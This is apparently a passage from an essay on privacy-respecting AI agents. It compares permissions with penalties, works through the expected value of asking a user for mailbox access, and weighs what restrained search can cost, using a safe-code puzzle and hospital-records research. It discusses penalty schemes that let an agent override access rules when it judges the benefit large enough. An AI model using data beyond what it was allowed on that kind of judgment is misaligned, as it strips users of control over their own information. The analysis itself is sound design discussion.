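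Permissions can allow too much or too little. They allow too much when someone files medical certificates under "Rooms", or when a label is wrong. Biéchy and colleagues always labelled asking the user as the least intrusive choice, but they concede that this may not hold if the user has to supply a photograph or a voice recording. Permissions allow too little when nobody anticipated a case. An assistant that has no access to a patient's allergy record may book her for a treatment that could hurt her. In such a case, a penalty lets a large enough benefit override the rule. This is the best argument for penalties, but it is also why they fail when the agent overestimates the benefit.

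Asking for permission avoids some of this. In the appointment example, the assistant could ask whether it may read the mailbox, at the usual cost of 0.5. If the user agrees, it gains 2.4. If she refuses, it can still ask her when she is free, for 1.5. With a probability *p* that she agrees, the request is worth

−0.5 + 2.4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) = 1 + 0.9*p*

If *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%, that is more than the 1.5 from asking when she is free. The assistant may then use the mailbox, without anyone having to foresee the case. This works only when the person who answers has the right to give permission, as the user does for her own mailbox but not for her doctor's.

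### What restraint can cost

An agent that stops looking once its task is done will miss things that nobody asked it to find. The empowerment agent, safe in its corner, is the extreme case, but a more reasonable agent can miss discoveries too. REVOIR, for example, looks only one question ahead, as its inventors acknowledge. Suppose two notes each contain half of the code to a safe with a prize worth 10 points inside, and the safe locks for good after one wrong attempt. If the code is long, either note alone is worth almost nothing, so an agent that values them one at a time reads neither, though it would read both if it planned two steps ahead.

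The problem is harder for data minimization, which requires a purpose before the search begins. A researcher who looks through hospital records for one side effect may notice another that she had no reason to suspect. If she had been limited to the data needed for her first question, she might have missed it. Aquinas would probably have left it to her prudence to decide how widely to look.

How much a system loses by stopping its search early depends on its job. A booking assistant may miss a slightly better appointment. A research system may miss what its designers hoped it would find, so they have more reason to let it search widely. They can reduce the risk by limiting it to a closed collection of lawfully obtained data, where even a very long search can't reach anyone's private mailbox.
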